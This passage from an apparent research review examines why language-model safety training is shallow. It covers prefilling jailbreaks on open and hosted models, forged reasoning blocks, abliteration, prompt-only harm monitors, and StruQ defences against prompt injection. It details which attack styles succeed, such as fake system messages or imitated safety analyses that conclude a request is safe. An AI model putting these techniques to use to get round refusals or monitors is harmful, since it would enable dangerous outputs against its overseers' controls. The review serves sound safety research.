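Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't. If the chat model gives the refusing token a probability of 98% and the base model gives it 30%, the divergence is about 1.09. If the probabilities are 90% and 85%, the divergence is about 0.01.

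For both the Llama-2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the reply and about 0.5 later on.

Base and chat models also differ in ways unrelated to safety, such as tone and formatting. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing Llama-2-7B-Chat with a copy fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. The divergence again fell as the reply went on. The two models shared more than half of their ten most likely next tokens, and the overlap grew with the length of the reply.

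Low divergence late in the reply on these curves doesn't prove that safety training had no effect there. Text usually becomes more predictable as it goes on, so two models might agree more about later tokens regardless of their training. The text the models write is stronger evidence.

### Refusals that continue themselves

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the HEx-PHI instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". One Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

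Qi and colleagues tested how much these stock phrases contribute to safety by prefilling them in base models, which have had no safety training. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmful:

| Base model | No prefill | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

A base model can evidently finish a refusal once it has the first few words. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by making those words likely, without changing anything after them.

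The reverse experiment prefilled the chat models with the first k tokens of a harmful answer. As k rose, the attack success rate climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 42.1% with five tokens, and increasing the prefill from 20 to 40 tokens raised it by less than one percentage point.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training misses this weakness because it rarely covers replies that start out harmful. People who write example replies for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write half of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

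### Training the model to turn back

If missing examples are the cause, adding them should fix the problem. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that start with harmful text and then turn into a refusal.

The model from the previous section must not give away the ending of a detective novel. A training example for it would contain the user's question about the murderer, followed by a reply in which the model starts to name the culprit, stops mid-sentence and says it can't reveal the ending. Such examples read oddly, so they don't turn up in normal training data.

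The researchers made 256 sets of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. In half of the training cases, the refusal came straight after the request. In the other half, it came after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. To keep the model useful, they also trained it to reproduce its original replies y′ to harmless instructions x′. The fine-tuning minimised:

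0.2 × average of [−log P(r | x, h1, ..., hk)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first term makes refusal more likely even after a harmful start. In the invented example, this change lowers the figure from 90% to 5%.

The table shows attack success rates before and after the extra training. The last two rows are for an attack that samples replies under many decoding settings to find one that doesn't open with a refusal.

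| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. This addresses the concern about predictable text, because it shows that divergence can stay high late in a harmful answer if training pushes the model to change there. The repaired model did only slightly worse in a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, with a win rate of 49.5%, down from 51.8% before the repair.

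This experiment alone doesn't show that the harmful openings caused the improvement, because any further safety training might have helped. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. With a 25-token prefill, the attack success rate was 75.3% on the first copy and 3.8% on the second. More ordinary refusal training therefore left the model highly vulnerable to this attack, which strongly supports Qi's diagnosis.

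The second copy's protection weakened with longer prefills, though. Attacks on it succeeded 9.0% of the time with 50-token prefills and 20.9% with 100-token prefills. Qi and colleagues tested prefills of up to 40 tokens, well within the range they had trained on, so their results may somewhat overstate the protection.

Bach and colleagues also repeated the repair, and the success rate of prefilling fell from 23.0% to 0.8%. Their starting rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat is far below Qi's, so the drop is more informative than the exact rates.

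### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues also tested the diagnosis with fine-tuning attacks. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens of the reply.

They then repeated this kind of fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, strong on the first five tokens and weak on the rest, which preserved most refusals. The attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. On Gemma, it was 1.9% with the penalty and 81.6% without it.

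This is good evidence that the opening of a reply controls refusals in these models. The penalty doesn't protect open-weight models, because an attacker who fine-tunes their own copy would leave it out, but a company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model could impose it. The repair from the previous experiment gave only partial protection against harmful fine-tuning.

### The request still registers as harmful

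None of these experiments show whether a prefilled model fails to detect that a request is harmful, or detects it and answers anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined this question in four small open-weight models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters).

Kwon trained a linear probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's hidden state at the last token before the reply, then prefilled the reply with a short affirmative phrase. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Across the four models, the average for the answered harmful requests was between 0.91 and 0.98.

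The prefill can't have lowered these scores because, as Kwon points out, a model of this kind computes the hidden state at each position only from that position and earlier ones, and the prefill comes later. He found that a request can score very high for harm and still get a harmful answer. When he used a weaker prefill that left 41 of 70 requests refused, requests with higher harm scores were refused more often, though the relationship was only moderate (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72). The harm signal therefore seems to have some influence on refusal, but a strong prefill overrides it.

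### Putting the harm signal back

Next, Kwon added the probe's harm direction to the hidden states during the reply, to see whether the model would refuse again. He ran this on 100 harmful requests with Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Only where the model's own text begins | 9% |
| First half of the reply | 42% |
| Whole reply | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |

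The reply here is only 22 tokens long, including the prefill, so even its second half would fall near the start of a normal answer. The halves are also hard to compare because only the first contains the prefilled words. When Kwon added the signal only to the model's own early tokens, he got at most 3% refusals. The 42% therefore depends on changing the hidden states of the prefilled words and then continuing to add the signal for a few more tokens, so it doesn't show that early tokens in general have this effect.

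Kwon replaced a hidden state at the start of the reply with one from a harmful request, which brought back 100% of refusals. A state from a harmless request did the same, so he concluded that the replacement only disrupted the prefill. Adding the harm direction passed a similar check. In a test at one fixed layer, it restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. Some random directions reached 60%, however, so the harm direction's effect is real but fairly nonspecific.

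A fuller version of the intervention worked better. Using one set of requests, Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states when it refused and when it had been prefilled, then added this difference to the hidden states during replies to another set. Refusals rose to 74%, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 12% to 18%. Phi-3-mini gave similar results.

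### The same dependence without safety training

Kwon also looked at how the prefill keeps influencing the reply after the model starts writing. Models use attention to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one. He blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words and, as a control, blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the input.

On the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% in the control. Blocking attention later in the reply had almost no effect. The base model's result is more revealing because that model had no safety training to defeat. The same early block cut its harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

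Kwon concludes that the prefill works mostly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text in front of it, and that it doesn't seem to depend mainly on switching off a safety mechanism. Safety training still has an effect, because the chat model tends to fall back on refusing once the prefill's influence is blocked, while the base model does not. When the block made compliant words less likely, about 24% of the lost probability went to refusing words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model.

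This conclusion is plausible, but it comes from one independent researcher's work on a few small models. Most of the internal experiments used only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. Prefilling also reduced refusals in larger models, from 98% to 24% in one with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion. But on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content without bringing back refusals. Kwon detected refusals by matching stock phrases, but he also read a sample of 48 replies without such phrases and found that 45 were harmful.

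### A monitor that reads only the prompt

A prefill can't change the hidden states of the request, so a monitor that reads only those states gives the same result with or without the prefill. In Kwon's test, the harm probe flagged every attacked request and none of the harmless ones.

These perfect scores don't mean much, because the test was easy. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, like those used to train the probe, and the harmless ones were ordinary, obviously harmless instructions. On unsafe requests with different wording, the probe's average score fell from 0.97 to 0.49. Kwon tried to fix this by training the probe on a second source of harmful requests. The new probe gave unsafe requests higher scores, but it wrongly flagged 64% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. The original probe wrongly flagged 12% of them.

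Kwon acknowledges that the idea isn't new. A prefill also can't alter the request that an external input filter reads, and a jailbreak that disguises the request can get past both kinds of monitor. Even so, checking the request separately is an obvious precaution for a hosted model that accepts prefills.

### Three explanations for shallow alignment

Qi's explanation is that models rarely see a harmful opening followed by a refusal in training, so they don't learn to refuse once a reply has started that way. Preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals*, a study led by a different Qi, found that the signal distinguishing better replies from worse ones is often concentrated in the early tokens.

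A second explanation is that models tend to keep their output consistent with earlier text, which also helps forged turns work. Kwon's results with base models support this, as does the finding that base models completed a refusal after a few prefilled words.

If this is right, replies should also be vulnerable after their first words, and Lyu and colleagues found that they are. Harmful text inserted well after a refusal had begun could turn the reply back towards a harmful answer. Training models to refuse after harmful openings helped less against this attack than against prefilling. When the harmful text was 50 tokens long, the attack succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% for prefilling.

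*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looks for the tendencies to continue and to refuse in individual attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention. Silencing some heads, which it calls safety heads, made jailbreaks more successful, and silencing others, which it calls continuation heads, made them less successful. But it names them by their effect on attack success, which doesn't establish that the continuation heads handle ordinary continuation. In Kwon's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, silencing any single head left refusals of plain harmful requests unchanged, so the division may not be this neat in every model.

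The third explanation, from Bach and colleagues, is that gradients, which determine how much each training example changes the weights, are stronger for early tokens. They argue that this is partly because early tokens influence every later prediction. Safety training would then change the model's predictions of later tokens too little. The paper defines a way to measure gradient size at each position, but its main results are measurements of divergence and counts of tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does. These counts are highest at the start of the reply, where training changed the model most, so it is odd to treat them as a sign of too little training. Most of the favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

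Qi's repair is also evidence against the idea that models learn poorly at late positions just because those positions are late. Many of its training refusals began dozens of tokens into the reply, and 256 examples were enough to change the model's behaviour there.

### How continuation could weaken the gradient

Lyu and colleagues offer a version of the gradient explanation that avoids this problem. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, has a size of:

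push = 1 − p

Here p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a word near the end 90%. The push is then 0.95 on the first word and only 0.10 on the later one. Because the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, training has little left to change after the opening, and the gradients are concentrated on early tokens.

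This also explains why the repair works. The model gives a low probability p to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so the push is strong however late the refusal comes. The same explanation fits fine-tuning attacks. When Qi and colleagues trained a chat model on harmful answers, they measured much larger gradients at the first few tokens, which are the ones a model with refusal training gives the lowest probability.

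The proof by Lyu and colleagues assumes that p gets close to 1 after the opening. In their measurements on two Llama base models, p rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language, since there are many ways to word the same thing. That is reasonable, but at 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, so the measurements support a gradient that weakens later in the reply but doesn't disappear.

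Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a different proof, in which the gradient vanishes at positions after the reply's harmfulness is decided. Roughly, if the opening has already settled whether a reply is harmful, later tokens can't change that, so training gets no signal from them. Young's account depends on whether the reply's harmfulness is still undecided, while the account by Lyu and colleagues depends on whether the next word is still hard to predict.

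### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations partly concern different stages. Continuation describes what happens while the model writes, and the other two explain why safety training didn't prevent it. All three could be true, but they lead to different predictions about training.

One useful experiment would be to train on ordinary refusals while giving their later tokens extra weight. If models are vulnerable to prefilling because later positions get too little gradient, this should make them more resistant. If the problem is a lack of examples that refuse after a compliant opening, it should do very little, because the later tokens in ordinary refusals all follow a refusing opening. Extra training on plain refusals worked poorly, which suggests that missing examples are the problem, but Lyu and colleagues didn't vary the weight of later tokens.

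Another experiment could distinguish between the two proofs by training a model on refusals with standard openings but later wording that is hard to predict. Researchers would need to measure the gradients at each position directly during safety training. The proof by Lyu and colleagues implies larger gradients on the later words, while Young's implies that those gradients should stay small, since the reply is harmless whatever the later words are.

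Kwon suggests testing the continuation account by training two matched copies of a model, one with shallow safety training and one with deep, and then blocking attention to the prefill in both. If deeper training makes a model more inclined to refuse, the deeply trained copy should shift more probability to refusing words than the shallowly trained one.

Such comparisons matter more as training methods change. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and proposes that the model explicitly assess safety early in its reply. *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) reports that a method based on the model's reasoning keeps divergence from the base model high throughout replies to safety-related requests. High divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but only attacks on those positions can test whether the change made them safer.

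## How often does prefilling succeed, and what does it add for an attacker who holds the weights?

*Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* (Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) used prefilling to get past the refusals of early open-weight models. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion applied prefilling to hosted models in 2024. They jailbroke the entire Claude family by combining it with a random search for a suffix, according to *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026). Most early studies tried only a few prefills on a few models, so they couldn't show how widespread the weakness was.

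### 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models

Struppek and colleagues ran a much larger test in early 2026. They attacked 50 open-weight models, 13 of them base models, with the 179 requests in ClearHarm, which are unambiguously harmful and mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared 115 prefills for each request, five versions of each of 23 kinds.

Two models judged the replies without seeing the prefills. One, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, scored each reply from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone carry out the request, and the other, Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled each reply as harmful or not. In the main results, a reply counts as a success if gpt-oss-safeguard scored it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful.

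The researchers report two success rates. Let s(r, a, v) be 1 if version v of prefill kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. Then:

best attack = the highest value, over all kinds a, of the share of requests with s(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one v

any attack = the share of requests with s(r, a, v) = 1 for at least one a and v

The best-attack rate allows five tries per request, and the any-attack rate allows 115. Because model output is partly random, that many tries would produce some harmful answers even without a prefill, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. For a five-try baseline, they split these replies into 23 groups of five and used the group with the most successes.

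| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | Best kind of prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Any prefill, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefill in its reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
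| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

With 115 prefills to choose from, an attacker could get a harmful answer to nearly every request from most of these models. But on DeepSeek-R1, repeating requests without a prefill already worked for 83.2% of them. R1 was less compliant on StrongREJECT, whose requests range from disinformation to violence. There, 115 tries succeeded on 21.7% of requests without a prefill and 90.1% with one.

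*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which reuses the 23 kinds of prefill, subtracts the baseline to isolate what prefilling adds:

prefill attack rate = P(comply | x, a1, ..., ak) − P(comply | x)

This subtraction, applied to the last two columns of the table, gives 91.1 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and 16.2 for DeepSeek-R1. A low value can mean that a model resists prefilling or that it usually complies with harmful requests without a prefill, so interpreting it requires the baseline.

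The measured benefit of prefilling Llama-3.1-8B depends heavily on the baseline. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that the model refused over 93% of 100 AdvBench requests without an attack, but that at least one of three simple prefills worked on 90% of them. In the test by Struppek and colleagues, it answered 93.3% of ClearHarm requests at least once in 115 tries without a prefill, and 98.3% with one. Prefilling therefore added more than 80 points in the first study and 5 in the second. The studies also used different requests and judges, but the number of tries probably explains much of the gap. For someone who runs Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, prefilling mostly saves time, since asking repeatedly works nearly as well.

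Larger models weren't more resistant to prefilling. Across Llama 3 chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the any-attack rate stayed between 96% and 99%. Without a prefill, at least one of 115 tries succeeded on 88.8% of requests with the smallest model and 67.0% with the largest, so prefilling removed nearly all of the largest model's advantage. In one Qwen3 family of reasoning models, the any-attack rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

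### What makes a prefill effective

Averaged over the six models in the table (with gpt-oss-120b's reasoning skipped), the best-known kind of prefill, a generic agreement to help, succeeded on 19.6% of requests. An agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47.1%. The three most successful kinds imitated an internal system message (73.7%), cited an invented scholarly source (67.5%) or began a set of instructions (67.3%). Prefills with reversed or broken-up words seldom worked.

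Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that trivial formatting can affect how often prefilling succeeds. On Qwen3-8B, a prefill written for the request succeeded 61% of the time, and a small change to its ending raised this to 98%. The same change made little difference on Gemma-7B, where all three prefills together reached only 22%. Gemma often began to comply with the prefill and then broke off to refuse, sometimes partway through an idea.

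They suggest that a model may reject openings that don't resemble its usual style. None of their three models naturally began a reply with the stock word of agreement used in most prefill tests, even when the request was harmless. A developer who tests a defence only against that opening could therefore overestimate how strong the defence is.

Simple prefills also need little compute. All the prefill tests on the three models took about 7 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, while GCG took about 64 hours on the first 100 requests and did far worse. GCG's published success rates on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis acknowledge that their version is at the low end. The comparison is therefore better evidence about running time than about how well GCG can work.

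They also used gradients to optimise a string at the start of the reply. The current version of their paper uses "sockpuppetting" only for this combined attack. The best version succeeded on 31% of requests to Gemma, more than the simple prefills. On Llama and Qwen it did worse than the simple prefills, although the optimisation took about 119 hours of computing for the three models.

### Prefilling a model's reasoning

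An attacker can prefill a reasoning model in two places, and Struppek and colleagues tried both. The attacker can start the reasoning block and let the model continue it, or close the block and start the final answer.

On gpt-oss-120b, prefilling the final answer worked far more often than prefilling the reasoning. When the reasoning was prefilled, the model usually explained why it couldn't allow the request and then refused, and the any-attack rate was 25.1%. With an empty reasoning block and a prefilled final answer, the rate was 100%. Skipping the reasoning without prefilling any of the answer raised the 115-try baseline from 0.6% to 29.6%. Much of this model's resistance evidently depends on reasoning about the request first.

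Prefilling an empty reasoning block doesn't stop every model from reasoning. Qwen3-Next Thinking and the other recent Qwen reasoning models mostly kept reasoning after the closing marker.

Prefilling the reasoning worked much better when the text resembled the model's own reasoning. The researchers found that gpt-oss-120b usually begins its response to a borderline request with a short safety analysis. They prefilled an imitation of this analysis, adapted to each request, which concluded that the request was safe, and this succeeded on 92.2% of requests. None of the 23 generic kinds of prefill succeeded on more than 17.3% when placed in the reasoning, even though one of them also imitates a safety check with a favourable verdict.

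The effect therefore doesn't come from the conclusion alone. Ye and colleagues likewise found that forged reasoning works mainly when it has the right style, though their forgeries were in user messages and these were in the real reasoning block. The imitation was also more detailed about each request than the generic version, so style may not account for the whole difference.

On Qwen3-Next Thinking, imitating the model's reasoning about harm raised the best-attack rate from 32.4% to 54.8%. Ending the reasoning right after the imitation raised it to 83.8%.

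### Does it count if the model refuses afterwards?

When a prefill in the reasoning worked on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking or a Qwen3 model, the harmful material was typically almost all in the reasoning block, and the final answer often contained a refusal. Struppek and colleagues count these replies as successes because the material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code.

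That is the right choice for someone running the model locally, who can read the reasoning, but not for a chat service that shows users only the final answer, which here is a refusal. The success rates don't separate replies that end in a refusal from those that don't, so they don't show how often a prefill in the reasoning also changes the final answer.

The two judges also seem to disagree about such replies. The table shows the best-attack rate by each judge alone and when both had to classify the same reply as a success.

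| Model and position of the prefill | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, in the reasoning | 91.1% | 98.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, after skipped reasoning | 90.5% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, in the reasoning | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct, which has no reasoning block | 88.8% | 99.4% | 87.2% |

Each figure is for the kind of prefill that did best by that column's standard, so figures in different columns may come from different kinds of prefill. Even so, requiring agreement hardly changes the result when the model answers directly, but lowers it a lot when the prefill is in the reasoning. Qwen3-Next Thinking may therefore be less resistant than its 32.4% suggests.

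The strict rule is still safer, because a rate based only on Qwen3Guard would make a model that almost always refuses look easy to jailbreak. With no prefill, the success rate against gpt-oss-120b was 46.9% when judged by Qwen3Guard alone and 7.8% when judged by gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Do prefilled models become less capable?

A jailbroken model is less useful to an attacker if the prefill makes it worse at the task. Struppek and colleagues tested whether it does by adding prefills to harmless questions from MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

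When prefilling skipped gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from the normal 96.2% with almost every kind of prefill. The imitation system message, the most effective jailbreak of the 23, lowered it by 17.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by an average of 14.8 points from 70.3%. The prefill that imitates the model's own safety analysis leaves the reasoning in place, and it lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the generic prefills.

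Most prefills lowered the two Qwen3-Next models' MATH-500 scores little or not at all. The exceptions were mainly prefills that broke up the text, and these seldom worked as jailbreaks.

Most ClearHarm requests call for facts more than reasoning, so an attack can score well on them even if it damages the model's reasoning. Struppek and colleagues didn't test complex technical requests or check whether the harmful answers were correct. Their success rates therefore measure how often a model gives a detailed answer, not how often an attacker gets working instructions.

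### Results on hosted models

In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested six models through APIs that accepted prefills. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests with one fixed prefill, then tried having a second model read the target's reply and rewrite the prefill until the attack worked or reached the attempt limit. A language model judged the results.

The fixed opening succeeded on 91.0% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 57.1% to DeepSeek V3 and 4.0% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rewriting the opening raised the rate to between 85% and 100% on the four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, but only to 12.2% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's replies often stopped after a few words, so the researchers suspected an external filter.

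Claude was more vulnerable to a combination of attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and hides it in an invented scenario, succeeded on 63.7% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without prefilling and on 85.8% with rewritten prefills. All six models are now old.

In a test for Trend Micro, which offers a security scanner that includes this attack, Do found much lower success rates. He sent each model 420 attacks asking for malicious code or the hidden system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest success rate (15.7%), followed by Claude 4 Sonnet (8.3%). Among models that accepted the prefill, GPT-4o mini had the lowest (0.5%). He says he tested eleven models, but his results list ten.

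These figures are shares of single attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the any-attack rate. If each of Do's 14 versions of the attack had an independent 15.7% chance of working, at least one would work on 91% of requests:

1 − (1 − 0.157)^14 ≈ 91%

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower. Do's test shows that the attack can work on several commercial models, but not how much prefilling contributes. He gives no success rate for the same requests without a prefill, and many of his successes also needed an invented earlier conversation.

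### Newer models and injected reasoning

In a more recent test, *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) sent 100 AdvBench requests to the APIs for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from April 2026, is the newest open-weight model in any of these tests, and its API lets callers write the reasoning block. For the other two models, the researchers put imitation reasoning markers at the start of the answer. Google's own API for Gemini 3 no longer accepts prefills, but its OpenAI-compatible version still accepted them during the tests.

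| What the attacker supplied | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stock opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Opening written for the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Harmful reasoning | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful reasoning and stock opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Harmful reasoning and opening written for the request | 97% | 76% | 0% |

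DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge, so it graded its own replies as well as those of the other targets. One researcher checked 100 of DeepSeek's replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 92, which is reassuring, but the check covered only one of the 18 combinations. With the stock opening, DeepSeek started to comply and then refused in another 22% of its replies, which the table doesn't count as successes.

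The injected reasoning made both kinds of opening more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek, but it did almost nothing alone. Brůna and colleagues think this is because it ended with a complete sentence, after which the model could still refuse. An unfinished opening leaves far fewer natural continuations.

The style of the reasoning may also explain why reasoning alone failed. An older uncensored model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, wrote it, so it probably didn't resemble the targets' own. Generic text in gpt-oss-120b's reasoning also did badly, while an imitation of that model's usual analysis succeeded on 92.2% of requests. The present result therefore doesn't show that prefilled reasoning is harmless, and testing DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning in its own style would help distinguish the two explanations.

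At most 9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's replies to any attack contained even part of a harmful answer. But a test through an API measures the whole service, including any external filters, so it can't show how well the model alone would resist. Gemini's safety filters are off by default, so its rates are a better guide to the model's own behaviour.

### What does prefilling add when the attacker can change the weights?

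Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need prefilling to remove its refusals, because they can abliterate or fine-tune it instead. Struppek and colleagues compared prefilling with three abliterated models that others had published on Hugging Face. They sent each ClearHarm request to these models five times, without a prefill.

| Model | Best generic prefill, 5 tries | Prefill imitating the model's reasoning | Any generic prefill, 115 tries | Abliterated model, 5 tries |
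|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4% | 83.8% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 87.2% | not tested | 97.2% | 91.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90.5% | 92.2% | 100% | 98.3% |

The generic figures for gpt-oss-120b are with its reasoning skipped, and the 83.8% for Qwen3-Next Thinking includes ending the reasoning early.

Struppek and colleagues say abliteration works roughly as well as having all the prefills available. But with the same number of tries, abliteration beat the best generic prefill on all three models, by a wide margin on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The attacker also has to know which kind of prefill works best on a given model, which the researchers identified from the test results.

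GPT-5.2 compared each method's best answer to each request and judged which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. It chose the prefilled answers 86.9% of the time on gpt-oss-120b, but chose the abliterated models' answers 85.8% of the time on Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% of the time on Qwen3-Next Thinking.

The selection probably favoured prefilling, because its best reply out of up to 115 was compared with abliteration's best out of five. This weakens the result for gpt-oss-120b and strengthens the results for the Qwen models, where abliteration won despite the disadvantage. Prefilling's share of wins rose to 28.5% when the researchers used the prefill that imitates Qwen3-Next Thinking's reasoning.

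Abliteration can also damage a model's general ability, but Struppek and colleagues didn't test the abliterated models on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond. Prefilling at least leaves the weights unchanged, so the attacker can still use the original model for other work by omitting the prefill.

They didn't test fine-tuning either. The closest comparison is in Qi and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples was considerably more effective than even a 40-token prefill. Fine-tuning requires examples, suitable hardware and some technical skill, but only once. Afterwards the model answers harmful requests in ordinary conversation, without a prefill.

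Downloading a model that someone else has abliterated takes even less skill than prefilling, so prefilling adds little if a good uncensored copy of the desired model exists and the attacker can run it.

Prefilling is more useful when no such copy exists, for example just after a model's release. It could also get around training that protects the weights against abliteration. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence of this kind, tests prefilling separately because a model that withstands one attack may not withstand the other. Prefilling doesn't involve editing the weights or estimating a refusal direction.

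Some open-weight models are also too large for most people to run. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, and an attacker who reaches it only through DeepSeek's API can't abliterate or fine-tune the hosted model. They can still write the start of its reply, which got harmful answers to as many as 76% of requests in Brůna and colleagues' test.

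## Can roles be separated more reliably?

Attackers who can't prefill a reply often rely on the model treating their message or web page as text from another role. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training models to ignore instructions in a field marked as data, marking the role of every token, and repeating that mark in the model's deeper layers.

### A separate field for data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an application send the developer's instruction and the data it applies to as two separate inputs. If the instruction is to decide whether an email is a sales pitch, the email is the data. A front-end program joins the two with delimiters made from reserved tokens, and deletes any text in the data that spells out those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one spelling can join the text on either side into another.

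As the attacks on sanitised input showed, deleting markers doesn't stop an attacker who uses close substitutes, so StruQ also trains the model. It starts from two base models and an ordinary set of instructions, data and answers. It leaves half of the examples unchanged. In about a quarter, it adds an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the rest, it adds a fake answer with made-up delimiters before the extra instruction. The correct output is always the answer to the developer's instruction.

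The test used 208 tasks in which the data ended with an instruction to print a certain word. The table shows how often the models followed that instruction. TAP uses a language model to write and refine an injection for each task.

| Attack | Llama-7B, no defence | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction only | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer, real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
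| Fake answer, near-copies of the delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
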